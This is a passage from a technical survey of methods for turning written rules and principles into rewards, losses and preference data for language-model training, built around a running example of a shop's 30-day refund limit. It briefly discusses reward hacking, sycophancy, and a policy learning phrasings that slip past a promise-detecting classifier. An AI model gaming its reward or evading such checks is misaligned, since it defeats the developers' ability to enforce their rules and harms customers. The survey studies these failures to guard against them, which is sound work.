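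Models can also interpret the same written principle differently. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. Two runs of the same model agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be ordinary inconsistency, with a smaller part due to differences in how the models interpret the principle.

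Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting borderline ones using examples of pairs that those principles had classified correctly and incorrectly. This raised the majority vote's accuracy to 64.6%, close to the prompted model's 65.5%, and the two procedures then agreed 78% of the time. A developer who wants to audit the result can therefore use the vote with little loss of accuracy. Agreement between models barely changed, at 73%. Pairs whose label changes with the model or the procedure are good candidates for human review before training.

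### AutoRule

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, use extracted rules as a reward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, receives a pair of answers with the preferred one marked and explains why it was better. It then extracts rules from each chain of reasoning and merges the duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the original number. The main experiment used 256 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from a language model, so the rules reflect a model's preferences more than people's.

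During GRPO training, a small grader decides whether each answer satisfies each rule. The share of rules satisfied, $r_{\text{rules}}$, joins the reward model's score:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{rm}} + 10\,r_{\text{rules}} - 7.5 - \beta_{\text{KL}}\,\text{KL}$$

The factor of 10 brings the rule score to roughly the same range as the reward model's. Wang and Xiong sampled only two answers per prompt, so the GRPO formula gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however large the gap. Apart from the KL term, the rules therefore matter only when they reverse the reward model's order. An answer that satisfies an extra 20% of the rules can overcome a reward-model deficit of up to 2 with the factor, but only 0.2 without it. The −7.5 doesn't affect the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

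Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B with the same reward model throughout:

| Training | UltraFeedback win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.9% | 15.1% | 7.98 | 7.38 |
| GRPO, length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 7.58 | 7.00 |
| GRPO, tuned to control length | 75.9% | 16.8% | 7.45 | 7.35 |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 7.88 | 7.83 |

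The UltraFeedback column compares each model with the fine-tuned model that training started from. The AlpacaEval column compares it with GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for graders' preference for long answers. AutoRule's headline gain of 28.6% is a relative increase, from 16.8% to 21.6%, or 4.8 percentage points. Wang and Xiong extracted separate rules for MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. AutoRule's second-turn score there rose by 6.1% over plain GRPO, while its first-turn score fell slightly.

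The extracted rules don't explain all of the improvement. The grader's prompt also included a hand-written instruction that an answer had to be concise before any rule counted as satisfied. Wang and Xiong tested two versions that left out the conciseness wording, the factor of 10 or both. These versions scored 14.5% and 16.5% on AlpacaEval, no better than the best baseline.

To test whether the rules make reward hacking less likely, Wang and Xiong trained AutoRule and the three GRPO baselines for two passes over the data and evaluated checkpoints on 128 examples from each benchmark. UltraFeedback win rates were similar at first. After step 52, plain GRPO and the version with a length penalty began to decline, while AutoRule and the version tuned to control length held steady. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of the baselines. With 128 examples, a win rate near 20% has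 a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so that lead is suggestive at best. The UltraFeedback result does not show that rules are necessary, since controlling length also prevented the decline.

Extracted rules offer little protection when the labels are wrong. If the shop's annotators consistently reward unauthorised refunds, the reward model will learn to score refunds highly and R1 will probably extract a rule about accommodating the customer. The two signals would then contain the same error and reinforce each other.

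### Asking people for their reasons and values

A more direct remedy is to ask people why they chose an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only the choice might infer that people want more detail. But the annotator's written reason was that the shorter answer, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed snarky and dismissive.

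Grounded Constitutional AI derives half of its principles from annotators' written reasons and the other half from survey answers about how AI should behave in general. The survey captures concerns that even better explanations of individual choices would miss. If a model already behaves well in some respect, its answers will rarely differ on it, so annotators have no reason to mention it. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the written reasons but 11.5% of the survey answers, and safety in 2.5% and 10.7%, respectively. Likewise, if none of the shop's sampled answers promised a late refund, the preference data would not reflect the 30-day limit.

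Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare a ten-principle constitution made this way with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. For their own use, 41 preferred the new one and 10 the old one. A separate group of 50, who saw the principles one at a time, showed no clear preference for those from the new list and rated those from the old list as slightly fairer. People apparently preferred the new list for its overall coverage rather than for the quality of its individual principles.

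The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution and read its answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 11% of answers from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% from the other model. The new method added both written reasons and survey answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The survey answers seem the likelier source of the safety gain, because the written reasons seldom mentioned safety.

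### Keeping 15 of 58 principles

Deriving principles tends to produce too many. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened an Anthropic constitution of 58 principles by looking for redundancy. Using one principle at a time, a model chose between two answers in each of 300 conversations. The researchers then built a graph linking principles that tended to produce the same choices. They removed near-duplicates and principles that didn't reliably fall into the same cluster when they resampled the data, which left 15. The procedure needs no human preferences, because it depends only on how the model's choices under different principles correlate.

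A model trained on the 15 principles scored 0.68 on resisting jailbreaks, compared with 0.58 for one trained on all 58 and 0.45 for the baseline. It also refused harmless requests slightly less often, and did about as well as the 58-principle model at declining misuse. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a model on 15 random principles, so the gain may come from the shorter list rather than from this way of choosing it.

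Principles picked because they predict human preferences well may still be hard to train into a model, at least with the small models and simple training method used here. Positively worded principles, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", had 27% higher odds of selecting the answer people preferred than negatively worded ones. After training, the pattern largely reversed. The models beat the baseline on principles such as avoiding aggression, but lost on broad positive ones such as respect for human rights. Averaged over all 58 principles, a grader preferred the trained models' answers only about 46% of the time.

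### When annotators depart from the text

So far the labels have served as the standard and the principles as an attempt to explain them. A developer with a detailed written policy would usually count a label that departs from the policy as an error. Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue for this approach to content moderation at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, with decision steps, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines.

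Three human annotators and three frontier models applied the same definitions to 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the broadest category, the humans were not unanimous about intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models in 84. For harassment, the rates were much closer, at 43 and 38. In a separate test on ordinary chatbot conversations, two models disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 when given the full text.

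Consistent judgements can still be wrong, so the 91 cases where the human and model majorities differed on intent are more informative. Berlin and Swanda examined all of them and found two recurring problems. Annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when the task was to decide separately whether each definition applied. They also flagged content that looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without checking it against the definition's conditions.

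The first reading is that the annotators made mistakes. This is convincing for the misfiled conversations, since confusion about the task is not evidence of anyone's values. Few people can remember 300 lines of exceptions, especially for several categories at once, whereas a model can reread the full text for every conversation.

On the second reading, the text left out something the annotators cared about. Someone who flags a death threat with no named target may have forgotten the condition, or may think that such threats should count. Berlin and Swanda treat these labels as errors because their definitions are meant to impose one interpretation. That is reasonable for a company that needs consistent labels, but it assumes that the definition is correct. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because Berlin and Swanda had refined the definitions by finding and fixing passages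 on which models disagreed. Some ambiguity remained even then, and in many of the remaining disagreements two models cited different provisions of the same document.

Showing annotators the relevant clause and asking whether they stand by their label would help separate the two readings. If the shop's annotators choose A because they didn't know about the 30-day limit, most will probably switch to B once they see it. If they still choose A because the customer wrote that the kettle arrived broken, the shop may need an exception for faulty goods. Someone with authority over the policy then has to decide whether to add one, since a higher agreement score wouldn't settle that question.

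### Principles as voters

Agreeing on the rules and applying them perfectly doesn't guarantee a sensible reward. Constitutional AI trains one preference model on comparisons made under different principles, so conflicts between principles are in effect settled by vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggested treating principles as voters and using the theory of elections. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, work out what this implies for training.

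Their model represents each answer as a vector $x$ and each principle as a direction $v_i$. Principle $i$ prefers $b$ to $a$ when $\langle v_i, b - a\rangle > 0$, that is, when $b$ lies further in its direction. In the basic case the reward is also linear, $r_\theta(x) = \langle \theta, x\rangle$, and training chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_{(a,b)\in P_i} \ell\big(r_\theta(a) - r_\theta(b)\big), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^z)$$

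where $P_i$ holds the pairs in which principle $i$ prefers $b$ to $a$. This $\ell$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The assumption of fixed directions is a strong one, though there is some evidence that language models represent many concepts in roughly this way.

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether the result satisfies two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every principle prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking that the reward can represent. Ge, Halpern and colleagues had already proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that linear rewards trained with Bradley-Terry and similar losses can violate both.

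The Pareto failure is surprising enough to deserve an example. Suppose two principles favour warmth and brevity, the warmth comparisons count twice as much, and training uses every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Warmth | Brevity | Learned reward, relative to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 0.01 | 6.01 | −0.003 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 0.55 |
| S | 4 | 0 | 0.86 |

Q ranks above P under both principles, but P gets the higher reward. The principles give opposite rankings for the other five pairs, which determine almost all of the loss. The loss is lowest when the rewards for R and S are moderately higher than P's, and the linear reward that comes closest to this has weights of −0.07 on warmth and −0.19 on brevity. Putting Q above P would hardly reduce the loss, because the two answers are nearly identical. But the same weights would give a new answer scoring 10 on both warmth and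 brevity a reward 1.45 below P's, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to be colder and more long-winded.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers. The proofs use specially constructed datasets, so they show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

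Ge and colleagues avoid both failures by replacing the loss with a rule that ranks answers by how many pairwise majority contests they win. The rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training but change the data. They prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two principles differ in direction and the differences between compared answers have the same length and point in all directions equally often. With such data, each principle's loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that principle. If $\theta$ misranked a pair on which all principles agree, turning it towards the agreed direction would reduce its angle to every principle and lower every loss, so $\theta$ could not have been the minimum.

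Both conditions matter. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* stated that uniform coverage would restore the guarantees, but the November 2026 text shows that Pareto optimality can still fail when lengths vary. Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is much harder in a representation with thousands of dimensions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much data it would take.

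Majority consistency fails even with ideal data, though this may not matter much. If 51% of the comparisons followed one principle and 49% another, the axiom would require the reward to follow the first and ignore the second, whereas most developers would want a compromise. Pareto optimality applies only when the principles agree. In the refund case, a principle of generosity favours A and the 30-day limit favours B, so a reward could satisfy Pareto optimality and still rank the forbidden refund first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a constitution leaves open "whose principles, which conflicts, and what tie-breakers". For the shop, the 30-day limit should always take priority.

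## Turning logical constraints into a loss, a reward or preference pairs

The shop doesn't want its 30-day limit traded off against generosity, so it may prefer to state the limit as a logical constraint. Someone has to translate the written rule into a formula, and a training method has to turn the formula into a training signal. Researchers have done this by penalising the probability a model gives to forbidden outcomes, by ranking sampled answers with a verifier, and by rewarding answers whose logical form resembles that of a reference answer.

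### From a sentence to a formula

"Refunds are available only within 30 days" translates to $\text{promise} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{older}$, where "promise" means that the answer promises a refund and "older" means that the purchase is more than 30 days old. This is logically equivalent to $\text{older} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{promise}$, the form used so far. But it is easy to overlook the "only" and write $\neg\,\text{older} \rightarrow \text{promise}$. That formula requires the assistant to promise a refund on every recent purchase and allows any answer about older ones, so it permits answer A.

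In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 open-weight language models translate descriptions into formulas. They compared each model's formula with the correct one by looking at which combinations of true and false values each allows. Precision is the share of combinations allowed by the model's formula that the correct formula also allows. Recall is the share of combinations allowed by the correct formula that the model's formula also allows, and F1 combines the two.

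The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged an F1 of 0.96 on logic puzzles whose text had been generated from formulas. It averaged 0.79 on a new set of 18 tasks, including sudoku and driving rules, and only 0.32 on 85 combinatorial problems. The weakest model scored 0.04 on the new set, and software failed to parse more than half of its formulas. Frontier models would presumably do better. Detailed descriptions raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46, and models did much better writing Python code than writing the numeric format that solvers read.

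Recall was generally higher than precision, so the formulas tended to allow too much. How bad this is depends on the application, and F1 measures it poorly. The correct refund formula allows three of the four combinations of "older" and "promise". Having no constraint allows all four and gets an F1 of 0.86. A formula that bans every refund promise allows only two and gets 0.80, although a shop worried about unauthorised refunds would much prefer the ban.

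Bortolotti and colleagues also built the formulas into classifiers. With the best prompt and format, gpt-oss-120b wrote an exactly equivalent formula for 16 of the 18 tasks. On a route-finding task, one formula allowed 1.75 times as many outcomes as the correct one, but this lowered the classifier's F1 by at most 0.03. The classifier had labelled examples, so it could still learn to avoid the extra outcomes. The shop can't rely on this, because its preference data favour the forbidden refund and will push the policy towards any such outcomes the formula wrongly allows.

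The models in these tests received a complete list of symbols with their meanings, so the scores don't measure how well the models choose symbols. Choosing them may well be the harder part for the shop, which has to decide whether "older" counts from the purchase or the delivery, and which vague assurances count as a promise.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced the standard way to turn a formula into a training penalty. Suppose a model gives each symbol $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being true. If the symbols are independent, the probability that a formula $\alpha$ holds is the total probability of all the combinations $z$ that satisfy it, and semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that total:

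$$P(\alpha) = \sum_{z \,\models\, \alpha}\; \prod_{i:\,z_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,z_i = 0} (1 - p_i), \qquad L(\alpha) = -\ln P(\alpha)$$

Suppose the shop's model gives "older" a probability of 0.9 and "promise" 0.4:

| Older | Promise | Probability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |

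The constraint holds with probability 0.64, so the loss is $-\ln 0.64$, or about 0.45. If training lowers the probability of a promise to 0.1, the constraint holds with probability 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09. Developers multiply this penalty by a weight and add it to the loss they already use.

Training can also reduce the loss by lowering the probability of "older", because the violating probability is the product of the two symbols' probabilities. In this example the loss falls by 1.41 per unit of probability taken from "promise" and by 0.63 per unit taken from "older". The model would then satisfy the rule partly by assigning a lower probability to 41 days being more than 30. The shop can prevent this by taking the date from its order system and fixing "older" at 1. The constraint then holds with probability 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and training can change only the probability of "promise".

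The formula also assumes independence, so it always gives 0.36 for these two probabilities. The actual chance of a violation could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4, depending on how often the model promises refunds in the cases it believes are old. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that independence is a modelling choice and that other methods represent the symbols jointly.

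Xu and colleagues derived the loss from a set of axioms and proved that, up to a constant factor, no other function satisfies them all. Under one axiom, making a constraint stricter can never lower its loss. Equivalent formulas therefore have the same loss, so the shop can write either $\text{older} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{promise}$ or $\text{promise} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{older}$. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, can change when someone rewrites a formula in an equivalent form.

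The original experiments used small neural networks, and the constraint described the shape of a valid output. In one experiment, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a grid of 16 nodes. Without semantic loss, 7% of its outputs were valid paths between the right points and 6% were the correct path. With semantic loss, 70% were valid and 29% were correct, so most of the additional valid paths were wrong.

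### Chance and cost

A probability of 0.64 sounds as if the shop's model mostly respects the rule. But an implication is easy to satisfy by accident. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, compare the probability that a formula holds with a baseline in which every symbol has a probability of 0.5:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\alpha) - P_0(\alpha)}{1 - P_0(\alpha)}$$

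For the refund constraint, the baseline $P_0$ is 0.75, because three of the four combinations are allowed. The shop's model therefore scores −0.44, well below chance. If the date is fixed, the constraint reduces to "no promise", the baseline is 0.5 and the model scores 0.2. The baseline depends on which symbols the developer treats as uncertain, so developers should decide this before comparing models.

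Richardson and colleagues measure how informative a constraint is as $-\log_2 P_0$, which gives 0.42 bits for the refund implication. They show that ordinary next-token training is a semantic loss for a formula stating that every observed token is valid. A text of $n$ tokens carries $n$ bits by this measure, which may help explain why next-token training works so well. It also suggests that a developer shouldn't expect much from a single implication.

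Computing $P(\alpha)$ is called weighted model counting, and it can take a lot of computation. The number of combinations doubles with each symbol, so 20 symbols have more than a million. Exact counting is #P-hard, so no known method is fast for every formula. In practice, software compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, and a backward pass gives the gradients. Marra and colleagues note that some formulas produce exponentially large circuits. Short business rules like the refund limit should produce much smaller ones.

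Getting the symbols' probabilities is a bigger obstacle for language models. Computing the exact probability that an assistant promises a refund would require summing the probabilities of every possible answer that contains the promise. Single-token probabilities aren't a simple substitute, because a word that makes a sentence true can still have a low probability when many other words also fit. After "A computer is not an", for example, one small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55%. Richardson and colleagues correct for this by adjusting each probability for the number of plausible continuations.

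### Logically consistent language models

Asking the model a yes-or-no question avoids much of this problem. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and use the probability of an affirmative token as the probability that the fact is true. They compute the semantic loss from these probabilities and fine-tune the model to reduce it. Compiling a formula and computing its loss took about 2.5 milliseconds.

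Their rules include implications, such as "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal", and negations, which require the model to accept exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". The main version of the implication rule fixes the first fact at its known value, as the shop should fix the date, so the model cannot satisfy the rule by denying that an albatross is a bird.

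The first experiment used Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules. The training facts covered 7 subjects, and the test facts covered 85. When the model was trained on only a limited set of facts, semantic loss raised its F1 on the test facts from 0.81 to 0.96 and the share of implications its answers satisfied from 0.83 to 0.99. A system that used a solver to correct the original model's answers scored 0.91 on both.

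Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered F1 to 0.03, because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The model still satisfied 72% of the implications, because the measure counts only rules whose first fact the model labels true. Consistency scores therefore mean little without accuracy scores. With 75% of the available facts, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as semantic loss, so semantic loss mainly helps developers who have rules but few labelled facts.

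In the second experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on different constraints:

| Model and training | Facts (F1) | Implication | Negation | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 70B, none | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7B, facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7B, negation constraint | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 7B, implication constraint | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
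| 7B, both constraints | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The small model trained on both constraints was more consistent on average than one ten times its size. The facts-only row is probably not a fair comparison, since that model trained on more facts than the constrained versions and still did worse than with no training. The paper's claim that the method doesn't harm fluency seems generous, since perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62 for the version trained on both constraints.

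These experiments improved short answers to factual questions. A shop could use the same method to train its assistant to answer "no" when asked whether a 41-day-old purchase qualifies for a refund. The assistant might still promise a refund in a warm paragraph to an upset customer, and none of the experiments tested whether the training carries over from short answers to longer replies.

### Preference pairs from a verifier

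Ranking complete answers avoids the need for symbol probabilities. *From Instructions to Constraints* (2024) describes a method called ACT, which uses a program to calculate how far each sampled answer satisfies a constraint. ACT then treats the answer that satisfies the constraint more fully as preferred, which produces preference pairs without human annotators. The program doesn't have to be differentiable, because it only supplies labels.

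For the late refund, a checker would rank B and C above A, but it can't rank B against C, since both obey the limit. The shop needs another preference pair, from a person or a grader, that ranks B above C.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to instructions for autonomous systems. The language model writes several responses to each task. Software turns each response into a controller, which determines what the system does in each situation, and verifies the controller against a set of specifications. In each pair of responses, the preferred one is the one whose controller satisfies more specifications. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

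If the shop scores answers by counting the specifications they satisfy, an answer that breaks the refund limit can score higher than one that respects it by satisfying more minor specifications. Averaging safety rules with equal weights has the same problem. The shop could avoid this by comparing answers on the refund limit first and using the other specifications only to break ties.

Some constraints apply to several answers at once. For example, the shop may want customers with equally old purchases to receive the same decision, however angry they are. ACT handles such constraints by sampling an answer to each prompt, scoring the combination, and giving every answer the label of its combination. That label can be badly wrong for an individual answer. Suppose one combination promises a refund to both customers and another declines the first and promises the second. The consistent combination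 scores higher, so the first customer's refund becomes the preferred answer, even if both purchases are 41 days old.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for many more constraints of this kind. Sycophancy, for instance, is hard to see in a single answer but obvious when a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. They recommend keeping a separate loss tied to correct data or rewards, because a model can satisfy a consistency constraint trivially, for example by promising everyone a refund.

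### Logical similarity as a reward

*A First-Order Logic–Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) proposes a reward based on how closely the policy's answer matches a reference answer in logical form, so it needs no trained reward model or fixed list of constraints. A translation model converts both answers into first-order logic, which can describe objects and their relations. A program matches terms with similar meanings, then scores how close the two formulas are to being equivalent, from 0 to 1. Training uses a version of GRPO with an added term that raises the probability of the reference answer.

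They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 30,000 examples from a safety preference dataset. A larger model then compared each trained version's answers with those of the untrained model:

| Training | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.0% | 2.4% | 96.6% |
| DPO | 28.7% | 54.0% | 17.4% |
| Logic reward | 22.8% | 52.1% | 25.1% |

The paper emphasises that the logic reward beats supervised fine-tuning, but this is a very weak baseline because fine-tuning on the dataset's short answers made the model much worse. The model trained with the logic reward lost to the untrained model slightly more often than it won, so the training did not help on this test. DPO, which also needs no separate reward model, did clearly better.

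The experiment doesn't include a policy trained with a conventional reward model, so it can't show that logical similarity can replace one. It also lacks a run without the logic reward, so we can't tell how much the other terms contributed. The reward averaged only 0.17 during training (standard deviation 0.30), so most answers apparently bore little logical resemblance to the reference. This is unsurprising for open-ended questions, where a correct answer can differ in logical form from the reference, as answer B does if the reference declines the refund and offers a repair. Jiang and Zhu acknowledge this limitation and expect the method to suit tasks that require strict logical consistency. On translating English sentences into logic, where the formula is the answer, their method reached 87.4% logical equivalence, compared with 85.0% for fine-tuning.

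Translation is a weak point here too. The paper's own illustration renders "All men are mortal" as $\forall x\,(\text{Mortal}(x) \rightarrow \text{Person}(x))$, which means everything mortal is a person. This reverses the implication, as in the refund example, and a reward computed from reversed formulas would reinforce the wrong answers.

### The logic inside DPO

Logic can also help explain training methods that contain no explicit constraints. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) starts from existing preference losses, including DPO, and works backwards to formulas that would produce them.

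The symbols represent whether an answer is valid under a given model, which roughly means that the model gives it a probability above some threshold. For a simplified DPO with no reference model, the central formula is that if the losing answer is valid under the policy, the winning answer should be too. The formula for DPO itself also includes the reference model. If the winner is valid under the reference and the loser is valid under the policy, the winner should also be valid under the policy. If the winner is valid under the reference but the loser is not, the loser should not be valid under the policy either.

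An ordinary semantic loss can't reproduce these preference losses exactly, because it counts each combination of valid and invalid answers either for the formula or against it. When both answers are valid, the simplified DPO counts that combination both for and against the formula, and it ignores the combination in which neither is valid. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser. The total for the winner is then $p_w p_l + p_w(1-p_l) = p_w$ and the total for the loser is $p_l$, which gives the ratio $p_w/p_l$ used in the loss.

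Any particular long answer has a tiny probability. Unless the developer adjusts for length, the plain implication is almost certain to hold because the policy is unlikely to produce the exact losing answer, so the policy can learn almost nothing from it. The ratio remains informative however small both probabilities are.

Richardson and colleagues calculate that varying DPO's logical structure could produce up to 4.3 billion losses. They tried four new ones on a model with half a billion parameters. The best won 52% of comparisons against the simplified DPO, and the other three won between 46% and 49%. The analysis has therefore been more useful so far for understanding losses than for improving them.

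DPO does not by itself enforce logical constraints. For the pair where B beats A, the simplified formula requires only that a policy that accepts A also accept B, so a policy that accepts both satisfies it. The formula also has no terms for dates or refunds, whereas the shop's constraint rules out the promise for every late purchase, whatever the alternative response.

### The right formula with the wrong meaning

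All of these methods assume that the symbols mean what the developer intended, but training may not ensure this. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both lead to the same decision, the system can represent pedestrians as red lights and still get every training example right. The mistake appears when someone reuses those concepts in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

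The shop could have the same problem. Suppose it refuses refunds on clearance items and on purchases more than 30 days old, and the assistant learns to treat clearance items as old purchases. Its decisions are correct until the shop waives the 30-day limit for Christmas gifts. The assistant then starts refunding clearance items as well.

The Llama 2 results provide something close to a real example. The version trained only on implications satisfied 98% of them and scored 0.98 on facts, but it scored 0.01 on negation because it gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation about 99% of the time. The implication constraint did not penalise the model for ignoring "not".

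Adding the negation constraint raised that score to 0.82, but the score on facts fell to 0.75. More constraints can therefore rule out some wrong meanings, but Marra and colleagues point out that they may still leave several interpretations open. Preference data don't settle which interpretation is right either, because annotators judge the final answer and not the symbols behind it. A more direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, for instance by having people mark which answers contain a promise.

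The seriousness of the objection depends on where a symbol's value comes from. If code calculates "older" from the order date, the policy can't change its meaning, although the shop may still have chosen the wrong date. "Promise" is more vulnerable because a classifier detects it, and the policy can learn to use phrases that customers understand as a promise but the classifier misses. The shop should test both symbols by changing one fact at a time. For example, the decision should change if the purchase was 20 days ago instead of 41, but not if the customer is angrier.

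Even with correct symbols, the limit isn't absolute, because penalties and rewards allow trade-offs. Marra and colleagues stress that penalties and rewards can't guarantee compliance on future inputs. If training reduced the chance of a forbidden promise to 1%, the semantic loss would be only 0.01, which a modest gain in preference reward could outweigh. A shop with 10,000 late refund requests a month would still promise about 100 refunds it doesn't allow, unless something checked the answers before customers saw them.

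## Rewards that combine rubrics, overall quality and code checks

In 2022, Sparrow's reward combined a preference score, rule scores and a little code. Newer systems often generate criteria for each prompt, as *Rubrics as Rewards* does, and their designers must decide how to combine those criteria with the rest of the reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in unusual detail. Its reward averages a rubric score, an overall quality score and the share of code checks that an answer passes.

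### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose the shop's prompt contains the customer's message about the kettle, the 30-day limit, and instructions to use at most 80 words and end with "The returns team". Before training starts, a small language model sorts the prompt into one of six task types, such as decision support or creative writing. GPT-5 then writes a rubric suited to that type and gives each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 is told to prefer criteria that distinguish between acceptable answers, because a criterion that every answer meets provides no training signal. For the shop, the rubric might be "declines the refund because the return period is over" (weight 3), "does not blame the customer" (2) and "offers a useful next step" (1).

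Another model reads the same prompt and extracts any explicit conditions that simple code can test, such as word counts, required phrases and list formats. It writes a Python function for each, and a trial run removes any that crash. The shop's prompt would yield two checkers, one for the length and one for the closing line. The 30-day limit, the shop's most important constraint, becomes a weighted criterion in the rubric instead, because detecting a promise takes judgement.

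During training, the grader judges each criterion separately as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The weighted average is the rubric score $s_r$. In a separate call, the same model rates the whole answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric, and dividing by 10 gives the overall score $s_g$. The share of checkers the answer passes is $s_c$. The reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha\, s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

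For a prompt without checkers, the reward is $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1 + \alpha)$, where $s_r$ is the rubric score and $s_g$ is the overall quality score. The weight $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. Weng and colleagues reason that early answers differ a lot in general quality, while later ones differ mainly in details that the rubric and code checks pick up better. They didn't test other schedules.

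Suppose all three refund answers pass both checkers. A meets only the criterion about blame. B meets the first two and partly meets the third with a vague offer of further help. C meets only the first. The grader scores overall quality out of 10, giving A a 9 for its warmth, B a 7 and C a 4.

| Answer | Rubric | Overall | Code | Reward at the start ($\alpha = 1$) | Reward at the end ($\alpha = 0$) |
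|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warmly promises the refund | 0.33 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| B: declines kindly | 0.92 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| C: declines and blames the customer | 0.50 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training uses a variant of GRPO. Like Dr. GRPO, it subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would give rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. Instead, it multiplies the differences by 6 to keep the advantages at roughly their usual size. A, B and C get advantages of −0.03, 0.73 and −0.70 at the start of training, and −0.75, 1.00 and −0.25 at the end. Training therefore reinforces B throughout, but barely discourages A's forbidden refund until the overall score has faded from the reward.

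### What each part contributed

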